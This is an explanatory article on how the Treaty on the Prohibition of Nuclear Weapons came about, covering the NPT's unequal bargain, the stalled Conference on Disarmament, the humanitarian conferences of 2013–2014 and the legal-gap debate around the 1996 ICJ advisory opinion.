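# The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons: a ban negotiated without the nuclear powers

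## What rules governed nuclear weapons before the ban treaty?

Parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), or ban treaty, promise never to develop, test, produce, possess, stockpile, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another state station them on their soil. A United Nations conference in New York adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017, and it has been in force since 22 January 2021. The vote was 122 to 1, with the Netherlands opposed and Singapore abstaining, according to the UN meeting summary, *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty*.

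*UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons* (UN News, 2017) reported that none of the nine states with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations, and that many of their allies also stayed away. This was unusual, because earlier nuclear agreements mostly came from the nuclear-armed states themselves, as when Washington and Moscow negotiated over missile numbers, or from forums where those states could block what they disliked. States without the weapons had written binding nuclear rules before, but only for their own regions. The 2017 treaty was open to every state, and two-thirds of those present and voting could adopt it. Delegates called the day historic after decades of stagnation in the older rules, most of which still apply.

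### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The most important of these rules are in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The United Nations counts 191 parties. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

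The two classes have different duties. Under Article I, the five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them. Under Article II, the others promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. Article III requires the others to accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that none of their peaceful nuclear material goes into weapons. The treaty does not require these inspections of the five. In exchange, the non-nuclear states get a right to peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV and a promise of disarmament in Article VI.

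That promise was included because the deal looked one-sided from the start. US government memoranda from the negotiations, published in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, record non-nuclear states' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". American negotiators therefore wanted the nuclear states to take on some obligations too.

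In a single sentence, Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces. This duty applies to all parties, not just the five nuclear-weapon states. It requires them to negotiate, but the article sets no timetable, names no forum and provides for no inspections. The drafters did set deadlines elsewhere. Under Article III, a non-nuclear state that joined at the outset had to start talks on safeguards within 180 days and have an agreement in force within eighteen months after that.

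How much Article VI requires is still in dispute, and a legal study of the clause, *The Meaning of Article VI*, describes the nature and exact scope of its obligations as uncertain. A nuclear-weapon state can argue that the sentence ties nuclear disarmament to general disarmament, so that warheads may wait until armies go too. A non-nuclear state can answer that the sentence lists separate subjects, and that the United Nations General Assembly, when it commended the treaty in 1968, asked the nuclear-weapon states to pursue negotiations urgently. (The International Court of Justice came closer to the non-nuclear reading in a 1996 advisory opinion.)

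The non-nuclear majority could not amend the NPT on its own. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of the five can block it. A general prohibition would therefore have to be a separate treaty.

Four nuclear-armed states are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and built a bomb. The UN still includes it in its count of 191 parties because the parties never settled whether the withdrawal took effect. India first exploded a device in 1974, after the treaty's 1967 cut-off for recognised nuclear-weapon states, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. Leaving is easier than joining, since Article X requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision.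 In November 2026, Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

### Umbrella states and nuclear-weapon-free zones

The NPT's two classes also hide a large difference among the states without nuclear weapons, because some of them rely on another state's. Under extended deterrence, a nuclear-armed state promises to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so that anyone who attacks the ally risks nuclear retaliation. Most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia have such an arrangement with the United States and are usually called umbrella states. A few NATO members in Europe also host American nuclear bombs. NATO governments hold that this is consistent with the NPT, because the bombs stay under American control and so have not been transferred.

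Umbrella states are thus legally non-nuclear, although their defence policies rely partly on nuclear weapons. Most support disarmament as a goal, but a rule against relying on nuclear weapons would conflict directly with those policies. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the 2017 negotiations. Its delegate explained her vote by saying that the ban treaty's core obligations were incompatible with her country's NATO commitments.

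Other states instead banned nuclear weapons from their territories through regional treaties, which Article VII of the NPT expressly allows. Latin America and the Caribbean came first, with the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967, and the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia followed. The Central Asian zone turned twenty in 2026 (The Astana Times, 2026). Each treaty has a protocol inviting the five nuclear-weapon states to promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members, but not all five have ratified every protocol.

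Through these nuclear-weapon-free zones, most countries in the southern hemisphere had already accepted a nuclear prohibition by 2017, so a global one would require little more of them. The zones had also shown that states without nuclear weapons could write binding nuclear rules among themselves. But no zone had taken a warhead away from a state that owned one.

### A forum that any member can stop

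New global rules were supposed to come from the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a body of 65 states that includes all nine nuclear-armed ones. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The last treaty it negotiated was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the Conference never adopted it because negotiations ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026). India was the main objector. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September.

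So a majority could rescue a treaty from a consensus forum. It could not bring this one into force. The negotiators had written in a condition that 44 named states, all with nuclear reactors at the time, must ratify first. By September 2026 the treaty had 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 were missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed; Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023. The condition was there to make sure that the states that mattered were on board, and it gave each of them a veto over everybody else. (The authors of the ban treaty chose a plain count instead: any fifty ratifications.)

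Countries have largely observed the test ban even though the treaty has not entered into force. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that oversees it, told the General Assembly that there had been more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 and fewer than twelve in the past three decades. It is hard to say how much of that restraint is due to the treaty, since the large powers had also halted testing for their own reasons, and the United States and Russia both threatened to resume it in late 2025.

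The Conference on Disarmament has negotiated no treaty since 1996. Before negotiating, its members must agree on a programme of work for the year, which also requires consensus. In 2013 a draft programme included a working group on fissile material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium from which states make bombs. *CD fails again*, by the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, reports that the draft lacked consensus and that the president did not put it up for adoption. Pakistan had for years resisted talks on ending production of fissile material, arguing that a cut-off would leave India with the larger stock. In March 2022 the members did agree on a text that recognised a "longstanding impasse", which is included in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026). Later that year they could not agree on a full account of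 their session. The Conference's president, Emilio Rafael Izquierdo Miño, told a UN committee that the annual report had been reduced to a technical paper with no reference to statements, documents or observers. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly* meeting summary, he complained that members had turned consensus from an aim into an easy veto.

Pakistan, which held the Conference's presidency at the end of the 2026 session, defended it by comparing it to a bus, which is not at fault if its passengers cannot agree on a destination (Associated Press of Pakistan, *International security environment deteriorated markedly*, 2026). The argument has some merit, because consensus keeps every major military power in the Conference, and those powers might soon leave a forum that could outvote them. But consensus also lets any single member block negotiations, so states that wanted to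 negotiate had reason to look for another forum.

### The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010

The NPT's parties also made disarmament commitments at review conferences, which they hold roughly every five years. Each conference's final document, if they agree on one, sets out what they intend to do next. These documents are political promises, not treaty law.

The NPT had an initial term of twenty-five years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. This decision gave non-nuclear states a single opportunity to bargain. On 11 May 1995 a conference of the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. In return, the parties set goals of completing a test-ban treaty, negotiating a fissile-material treaty, and making the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The extension was immediate and permanent, but progress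 on the goals depended on later goodwill. According to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, a history of the reviews from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, the extension made the treaty permanent but also institutionalised an unequal bargain.

In 2000 the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, including bringing the test ban into force, negotiating on fissile material, greater transparency and the eventual elimination of nuclear arsenals. By the 2005 conference, the attacks of September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq had shifted Washington's attention to stopping proliferators. The United States distanced itself from its earlier disarmament commitments, and the conference ended without agreement. In 2010, after Barack Obama had taken office and signed a new arms treaty with Russia, the parties agreed on a 64-point action plan covering disarmament, non-proliferation and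 peaceful uses. No review conference since then has produced an agreed document. The failure in May 2026 was the third in a row, Geo News reported in *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

Delegates at these conferences decide by consensus more out of habit than because the rules require it. The draft rules for 2026, included in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), allow a two-thirds vote on a matter of substance once delegates have exhausted all efforts at agreement and waited another forty-eight hours. Delegates have preferred to let final documents fail, presumably because a disarmament plan that the nuclear-weapon states had voted against would not change their arsenals.

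The five nuclear-weapon states had a much better record on reducing warheads than on keeping their specific disarmament promises. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and about 15,000 by 2017, the figure Costa Rica's delegate gave when the conference adopted the ban treaty. But the cuts came almost entirely from American and Russian decisions, and by the start of 2026 the total had fallen only to about 12,187, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimate reported in The Indian Express' *India deploys active nuclear warheads*. As for the specific promises, the test ban was not in force, talks on a fissile-material treaty had not begun, and the Middle East had no nuclear-weapon-free zone. The nuclear-weapon states were also modernising the weapons they kept, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to give them up, a point Iran's delegate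 raised in 2017. Many non-nuclear states concluded that they had kept their side of the NPT, under inspection, while the nuclear-weapon states had treated Article VI as an aspiration. Judging by the specific promises, that complaint seems right.

### The nuclear weapons convention that never began

A proposed nuclear weapons convention, modelled on the treaty that outlaws chemical weapons, would have both prohibited nuclear weapons and set out how states would eliminate them under verification. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament experts drafted a model text, which Costa Rica submitted to the UN Secretary-General. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, then a new coalition of campaigning groups, launched an updated version in 2007.

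Under the model convention, states with nuclear weapons would first take them off high alert, then withdraw them from deployment, then separate the warheads from their missiles and aircraft. Next they would disable each warhead by removing its pit, the plutonium core, and place the fissile material under UN control. A new agency would inspect weapons facilities and monitor the trade in materials. The convention would also end production of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium.

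From 1996 the General Assembly called every year for negotiations leading to such a convention. In 2007, 127 states voted for the resolution, including nuclear-armed China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. But a yes vote committed them to little as long as the owners of the largest arsenals refused to negotiate, as the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France did. The refusing states preferred what diplomats call the step-by-step approach, a series of separate partial measures as security conditions allow. The next steps were the test ban and the fissile-material treaty, both of which had stalled.

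The convention's supporters could not start without the nuclear-armed states. Most of the model text consisted of instructions for dismantling particular weapons and opening particular sites to inspectors, and only those states could carry out the instructions or supply the information needed to write them properly. In 2017 Iran's delegate still described a full convention as the first priority and thought the ban treaty might create momentum for one.

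## How did the humanitarian conferences begin the process?

From 2010, a loose group of governments, Red Cross officials and campaigners built a diplomatic effort around the question of what a nuclear explosion would do to people. Any state could ask this about its own population, even if it had no nuclear weapons and could not write instructions for dismantling those of other countries. The chairman of a 2013 NPT meeting called the effort the humanitarian initiative, and the name remained in use.

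### The Red Cross appeal and the wording of 2010

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that assists victims of war and promotes the laws of war, had called for a ban on nuclear weapons as early as September 1945. On 20 April 2010, two weeks before an NPT review conference, its president told diplomats in Geneva that military doctrine and power politics should not be the only terms of the debate (Kellenberger, 2010, *Bringing the era of nuclear weapons to an end*). Kellenberger claimed a "legitimate voice" for the ICRC because its delegate Marcel Junod had been the first foreign doctor to reach Hiroshima, and because the organisation had just studied whether anyone could help the victims of another bomb. It had found little capacity and no realistic plan at the international level. Kellenberger asked states to make sure that nobody used nuclear weapons again,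 whatever they thought about the legality of using them, and to negotiate a treaty to prohibit and eliminate them.

The following month, the NPT's parties included the subject in their final document for the first time. They expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons" and reaffirmed that all states must comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The parties adopted the document by consensus, so the five nuclear-weapon states accepted this language too. It committed them to no specific action, but other governments could quote it as agreed text whenever someone called the topic a diversion.

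In May 2012, Switzerland read out a joint statement on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons for 16 states. Later versions attracted 35 states that October, 80 in April 2013, 125 in October 2013, 155 in October 2014 and 159 on 28 April 2015. The statements created no obligations, but one sentence in the 2013 and 2015 versions kept away most states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents Related to the Conferences on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reproduces the sentence, which says that humanity's survival requires that nuclear weapons are never used again, "under any circumstances". That wording conflicts with relying on an ally to threaten nuclear retaliation. Australia therefore read out a rival statement in 2015 for 26 states, most of them American allies, which said only that nuclear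 war must never occur and warned that there were "no short cuts". Finland, Georgia, Iceland and Japan signed both. Japan had at first refused to join the larger group, but changed course in 2013 after the mayor of Nagasaki publicly attacked its refusal.

### Oslo, March 2013

Norway, a NATO member, held the first conference on 4 and 5 March 2013. In *Opening Statement at Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons*, Eide (2013), speaking as foreign minister, promised a discussion of facts that would not replace any established forum. He also explained why relief had become worth discussing. During the Cold War, people had expected either no nuclear use or an Armageddon that no relief effort could touch. Eide thought a full-scale exchange was now less likely than a few decades earlier, and the deliberate use of one or a few weapons more likely. Disaster planners can at least try to prepare for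 a single bomb dropped on a city.

Delegates came from 127 states. India sent its ambassador. Pakistan's presence is harder to classify because the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Revised list of participants* (2013) names two people for it, neither with a diplomatic title and one of them a lawyer and peace activist. The European Leadership Network counts both countries as participants, along with every NATO member except Bulgaria and the alliance's three nuclear powers.

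The five nuclear-weapon states jointly boycotted the Oslo conference. On the eve of the meeting, they sent several governments a common text warning that it would divert discussion from practical steps. Borrie and Caughley (2013), in *After Oslo*, an analysis from the UN's disarmament research institute, replied that those steps had made no progress for a decade and a half. They thought annoyance at the boycott had almost certainly helped persuade 80 states to support the joint statement seven weeks later.

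Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, issued a chair's summary instead of seeking a negotiated document. The summary needed nobody's consent, so no state could block it, as states had blocked work in the Conference on Disarmament. Eide reported that probably no state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion, that nuclear weapons had proved devastating in use and in testing, and that the effects of an explosion would cross borders. Mexico offered to host a second meeting.

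Campaigners already wanted a ban treaty. In Article 36's *Historic movement begins towards ban on nuclear weapons*, Thomas Nash, who directed the British campaign group, said the process could only lead to one. The European Leadership Network, by contrast, dismissed the idea that the initiative aimed to delegitimise nuclear weapons as a "faulty rumor". This denial fairly described what Norway had organised, but it soon stopped being true of the initiative as a whole.

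### The evidence

The simplest argument was medical. A nuclear explosion over a city destroys the hospitals and emergency services that survivors need. People who survive the blast and burns may develop severe dehydration from damage to the gut, or infections and bleeding because radiation has suppressed their bone marrow. Kellenberger noted that deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki rose two- to three-fold over the five years after the bombings. The chair of the Oslo conference wrote that it "might not be possible" to build an adequate capacity to respond. The chair of the second conference wrote that it would not be possible, and the chair of the third wrote that such capacity was unlikely ever to exist. The third chair added that preparation could still reduce the harm, for example after a terrorist attack with a crude device.

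The climate research was newer and more contested. In 2007 the climate scientists Alan Robock, Owen Toon and their colleagues modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each drop fifty Hiroshima-size bombs on the other's cities. They assumed the fires would lift about five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. In their model the soot blocks enough sunlight to cool the Earth's surface by an average of about 1.25 degrees Celsius and shorten growing seasons for years. Ira Helfand, a physician and anti-nuclear activist, combined such results with crop models and estimated in 2013 that up to two billion people could be at risk of famine. That figure counts people whose food supply would be in danger, not predicted deaths.

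These effects all depend on how much soot from the fires rises high enough to affect the climate. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated the fires and found that far less soot would rise that high. Robock's group objected that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn. If the higher estimates are right, a nuclear war between two countries could starve people in states that had no part in it. The conference chairs mentioned climate and food security only in general terms.

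The conferences' second subject was the record of accidents involving nuclear weapons. The journalist Eric Schlosser, whose book *Command and Control* came out in 2013, had obtained an official document describing more than a thousand accidents and incidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968. Many were trivial, but in 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In 1983 the Soviet officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false.

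Such cases are difficult to turn into a probability, and a defender of nuclear weapons can answer that the safeguards or the people involved prevented disaster every time. The chairs of the later conferences said the risk was growing, citing cyberattacks, human error and weapons on high alert. But they offered no estimate, and the number of warheads had fallen by about three-quarters since the 1980s. Their more careful argument was that even a low probability is unacceptable when the harm would be so large.

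### Who could speak with authority

As long as diplomats discussed deterrence, the experts were strategists and officials, many of them from nuclear-armed states and with access to secret information. A delegate from a small country could hardly contradict them about missile accuracy or an adversary's intentions. But doctors and relief workers everywhere know something about burns, harvests and refugee movements, and much of the evidence is public.

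The humanitarian focus affected who attended the Oslo conference. Three of Denmark's four delegates came from its emergency management agency, and Tuvalu sent the executive secretary of its Red Cross. The *Programme Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) lists the heads of the ICRC and the UN refugee agency among the opening speakers. Alexander Kmentt, who directed disarmament policy at Austria's foreign ministry and helped lead the initiative, later described the result as a democratic shift. In *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* (2021), he argues that the new focus opened the debate to more states and to people outside the usual circle of security specialists.

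Survivors gained most from the change. Japan's delegation at Oslo included Terumi Tanaka, secretary general of Nihon Hidankyo, the organisation of atomic bomb survivors that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. Kazakhstan brought Karipbek Kuyukov, an artist born without arms near the Soviet nuclear test site. At the second conference, survivors testified before the working sessions, according to the order in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements and presentations to the second conference on the humanitarian impact*. Testimony cannot establish whether deterrence works, but it made nuclear weapons harder to discuss purely as instruments of stability.

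The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) organised the activists. Physicians founded it on the model of the campaign that helped bring about the 1997 treaty against landmines, and by 2010 it was considering a move from the full convention to a simpler ban that non-nuclear states could lead. Norway made it the official civil-society partner at the Oslo conference. ICAN's *Together we will make this world free of nuclear weapons* (2013) records that it brought 50 campaigners and could comment after each session. More than 600 of its supporters gathered in Vienna in December 2014. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2017, three months after the ban treaty was adopted, for drawing attention to the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons and for its efforts towards a prohibition.

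Campaigners could not call a conference of governments, however, so they needed a core of states willing to commit money and diplomatic goodwill. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted the conferences, Switzerland coordinated the joint statements, and South Africa and New Zealand read out later versions. South Africa was especially influential because it had once built nuclear weapons and given them up.

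### Nayarit and Vienna

Mexico held the second conference in the state of Nayarit on 13 and 14 February 2014, with 146 states present. As at the first conference, India and Pakistan attended but the five nuclear-weapon states did not. Mexico widened the agenda beyond the effects of an explosion to cover the likelihood of one, including by accident, and the consequences for public health and economic growth.

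The chair of the Nayarit conference then went well beyond the evidence. He observed that states had eliminated other weapons after outlawing them, and called for a legally binding instrument and a diplomatic process with a timeframe and a suitable forum. "Nayarit is a point of no return," he concluded. These were his own views, and the delegates had not voted on them. But Mexico had moved the discussion from the weapons' effects to how states should respond, and it submitted the chair's summary to the NPT's preparatory committee that April. Acheson, Fihn and Harrison, in *Report from the Nayarit Conference*, saw momentum for a ban in the chair's call and in Austria's offer to host the next meeting.

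The Vienna conference of 8 and 9 December 2014 drew 158 states. The United States and the United Kingdom attended for the first time, and India and Pakistan also took part. China sent a diplomat whom the organisers accredited as an academic, while France and Russia stayed away. Austria wanted to consolidate the earlier findings and added a session on the law. The chair then concluded that no comprehensive rule prohibited the weapons everywhere. He also reported that many delegations supported a new prohibition, while others defended the step-by-step approach.

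### The objection about deterrence

The American delegate said he had come to listen. He acknowledged that radioactive particles from nuclear testing had entered the bodies of American children, and said the government had worked to reduce its arsenal because it understood such effects. But the United States would not support a ban, a convention or a fixed timetable.

This position reflected an obvious objection to the conferences, that everyone already knew nuclear weapons were terrible. The 80 states of 2013 had themselves conceded that the consequences had been known since the weapons were first developed. Deterrence also relies on that knowledge, because the threat of retaliation works only if the prospect is unbearable. More evidence of horror might therefore be a reason to keep the threat credible.

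Kmentt answers that supporters of deterrence weigh a belief, that nuclear weapons prevent large wars, against the known possibility that deterrence fails. If failure would be worse than governments had assumed, the case for deterrence is weaker even if the belief is correct. He adds that the usual calculation counts the populations of the adversaries but leaves out bystanders, who would suffer the fallout and food shortages without having agreed to rely on deterrence. He says the nuclear-weapon states never addressed this point in detail and instead criticised a possible ban.

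Kmentt is an advocate, and his reply does not show that deterrence fails or that disarming would be safer. Bystanders could also suffer if giving up nuclear weapons made a large conventional war more likely. The point about bystanders does refute the narrower claim that nuclear weapons concern only the states that own them. A state that might starve because of someone else's war has an interest in how that war is prevented, and this was enough to justify its taking part in the talks.

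### The Humanitarian Pledge

Because the Vienna summary had to reflect the disagreement among participants, Austria added a declaration in its own name. In it, Austria promised to work with others to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons" and to support efforts to stigmatise them. The declaration did not specify a treaty or a forum, so governments that wanted a full convention and those that wanted a short ban could both endorse it.

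When the NPT review conference opened in New York in April 2015, 66 states had endorsed the text. Support grew over the next four weeks as agreement on a final document became less likely, and Austria renamed its promise the Humanitarian Pledge so that other states could adopt it. The conference ended without an agreed document, but by its last day 107 states had endorsed the Pledge. The total eventually reached 127. No NATO member endorsed it, and Japan declined to, although it had signed the joint statement.

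## Was there a legal gap to fill?

The Humanitarian Pledge assumed that there was a gap in international law. In the original text, Austria asked all NPT parties to carry out Article VI fully and, "to this end", to pursue "effective measures" to fill the gap. Article VI also refers to "effective measures" on disarmament, so supporters could present a new treaty as a way to fulfil an existing commitment. But the Pledge did not define the gap precisely. Lawyers, campaigners and governments argued about it for the next eighteen months, and some denied that it existed.

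### The argument

Two campaign groups, Article 36 and Reaching Critical Will, set out the argument for the NPT review conference in spring 2015. Their joint paper, Article 36's *Filling the legal gap* (2015), is mostly a table of nuclear activities and the rules that apply to each. Together with the Pledge, it amounts to this:

1. The existing treaties on nuclear weapons cover only some activities and some parts of the world.
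2. Where they do apply, they treat states differently. The NPT does not forbid five of its parties to have what the rest may not acquire.
3. Separate conventions prohibit biological and chemical weapons outright and require states to eliminate them.
4. Nuclear weapons belong with these other weapons of mass destruction, so they should have the same legal status.
5. Article VI obliges every NPT party to pursue effective measures towards disarmament, and a prohibition would be one.

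States should negotiate a treaty that bans its parties from all activities involving nuclear weapons in all circumstances. As Acheson (2015) wrote in *Filling gaps*, an editorial written during the conference, such a treaty would also close loopholes that let states benefit from nuclear weapons while claiming to want them gone.

Elizabeth Minor described some of these loopholes in Article 36's *Presentation to NPT side event on Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The NPT does not stop the nuclear-weapon states from helping each other build warheads, or non-nuclear states from helping them do so. It also does not stop NATO members without nuclear weapons from helping plan their use. No treaty prohibited moving the weapons through a country's territory or required anyone to clean up land contaminated by nuclear explosions. Since the 1960s, the Treaty of Tlatelolco had explicitly prohibited its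 Latin American and Caribbean members from using nuclear weapons, so Minor's claim that no treaty explicitly prohibited use was overstated.

The phrase "legal gap" covered two different claims. One was that international law contained no general prohibition of nuclear weapons. The other was that no instrument existed for carrying out Article VI by eliminating them. Non-nuclear states could supply a prohibition by themselves, at least formally, but not a workable plan for dismantling other states' arsenals. The campaigners' paper promised a "framework and impetus" for elimination rather than such a plan.

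### What the law already prohibited

The table sets out the law as it stood before the ban treaty, with the biological and chemical conventions for comparison.

| Body of law | Making and possessing | Use | Elimination | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Forbids all parties except the five to make or acquire nuclear weapons | No rule | Duty to negotiate in good faith | Its parties, which do not include India, Israel or Pakistan |
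| Regional zone treaties (from 1967) | Forbid both | Forbid it, some only by implication; protocols restrain the five, with reservations | Members have no arsenals | Members, and those of the five that ratified a protocol |
| Test bans (1963 and 1996) | Forbid test explosions only | No rule | No rule | Parties to the 1963 treaty, which allows underground tests; the 1996 treaty is not in force |
| Law of armed conflict | No rule | Limits every attack but does not ban nuclear weapons by name | No rule | All states |
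| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Forbids both | Not in the text, but the parties agree that it is covered | Requires destruction, without inspections | Its parties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Forbids both | Forbids it | Requires destruction under inspection | Its parties |

Neither of the last two conventions has a privileged class of members. This difference struck Nystuen and Egeland (2016) in *A ‘Legal Gap’?*, the most careful study of the question from the time. They found it paradoxical that the law was least categorical about nuclear weapons, given how destructive they are.

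The comparison with biological and chemical weapons is good evidence that a rule was missing, but weaker evidence of what a new rule would achieve. The United States had already given up its biological weapons when the 1972 convention opened for signature. Washington and Moscow both helped negotiate the chemical convention, joined it and destroyed their declared stocks under inspection. No comparable group of possessors was ready to give up nuclear weapons. Even a possessor's signature did not guarantee compliance, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention.

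### The 1996 advisory opinion

Both sides in the dispute relied on the same advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the court whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court replied in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), which is not binding, but governments treat it as weighty evidence of what the law is.

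The International Court of Justice began by looking for a treaty that prohibited nuclear weapons. Some states argued that radiation is a poison and that treaties from 1899, 1907 and 1925 already outlawed poisonous weapons. The judges disagreed, because states had understood those treaties to cover only weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. They noted that states had outlawed other weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties. In their view, agreements limiting nuclear testing, deployment and possession might foreshadow a general ban but did not amount to one.

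The judges then turned to customary international law. A customary rule binds states without a treaty if they generally follow it and believe the law requires them to, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Opponents of nuclear weapons pointed out that nobody had used one in war since 1945. States that relied on deterrence answered that the circumstances that might justify use had not arisen. Since so many states openly reserved the right to use nuclear weapons, the Court could not find a shared belief that using them was illegal. General Assembly resolutions had condemned their use since 1961, but several had passed despite many negative votes and abstentions. The judges found, by eleven votes to three, that there was no comprehensive and universal prohibition of the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

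That left the general law of armed conflict, which the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom accepted as applying to nuclear weapons. It forbids attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, and weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The Court thought nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with such requirements. The United Kingdom had suggested that a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas might kill few civilians. The judges said they could not rule on this claim because no state had specified when such a strike would be justified or whether it would tend to escalate.

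The Court concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether this remained true in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it.

In the tied vote, the seven judges who opposed the paragraph disagreed among themselves about the legality of nuclear weapons. Three had also rejected the finding that no general prohibition existed. Another, Vice-President Stephen Schwebel, thought that a nuclear strike on a submarine far out at sea might well be lawful. The president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, voted for the paragraph but warned against reading it as permission.

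The unanswered question is a weakness in the opinion. As Nystuen and Egeland explain, the law separates the reasons for going to war from the rules for fighting it, and the rules for fighting apply whoever is in the right. If extreme self-defence could suspend those rules, they would seldom apply, because states commonly believe that the enemy started the war.

The Court unanimously found an obligation to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and to "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations, although the Assembly had not asked about disarmament. Article VI uses only the word "pursue". The Court interpreted the obligation as requiring a precise result, nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, and not just negotiation in good faith. But the opinion set no deadline, and no state can conclude a negotiation alone. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear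 weapons, tried to enforce the obligation by filing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014. Only the cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan went forward, and the Court dismissed them in October 2016 because it found that no legal dispute had existed when they were filed.

### Was Article VI enough?

Some lawyers who wanted nuclear weapons abolished objected to talk of a legal gap. In *Legal Gap or Compliance Gap?* (Arms Control Today, 2015), John Burroughs and Peter Weiss of the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms argued that the law was already adequate in substance. They said that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty required disarmament, and that the rules protecting civilians, combatants and the environment made any use of nuclear weapons unlawful. On this view, the nuclear-weapon states were breaking the law, and a new treaty would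 codify what was already illegal.

They also worried that the word "gap" could suggest that using nuclear weapons was currently legal. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, released in June 2015, already took a similar position, calling nuclear weapons lawful for the United States because the country had accepted no treaty prohibiting their use as such.

Burroughs and Weiss disagreed with the campaigners less than it seemed. They wanted an explicit prohibition of use among the measures that would bring states into compliance. In *Changing the Landscape* (2016), Burroughs accepted that carrying out Article VI would require new legal instruments, so one could speak of a gap "in that narrow sense". But Burroughs and Weiss also insisted that disarmament negotiations had to include the nuclear-armed states, which is a serious objection to anyone who hoped to satisfy Article VI without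 them.

The United States and several allies also considered Article VI sufficient, but drew the opposite conclusion. Paul Dean, in the article that Burroughs and Weiss were answering, argued that legal instruments on disarmament are effective only if the states with the weapons help negotiate them. He held that the United States was complying with Article VI by pursuing partial measures such as a treaty on fissile material. Russia and the United States also cited the thousands of warheads they had already cut. These governments saw security as the obstacle and argued that a state that felt threatened would not disarm just because a conference had adopted a treaty without it.

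Dean was right about what physical disarmament requires, and his argument explains why a ban might fail to remove warheads. But it does not show that the five were complying with Article VI. If each nuclear-armed state may decide for itself when conditions allow the next step, it can indefinitely postpone the result that the Court described.

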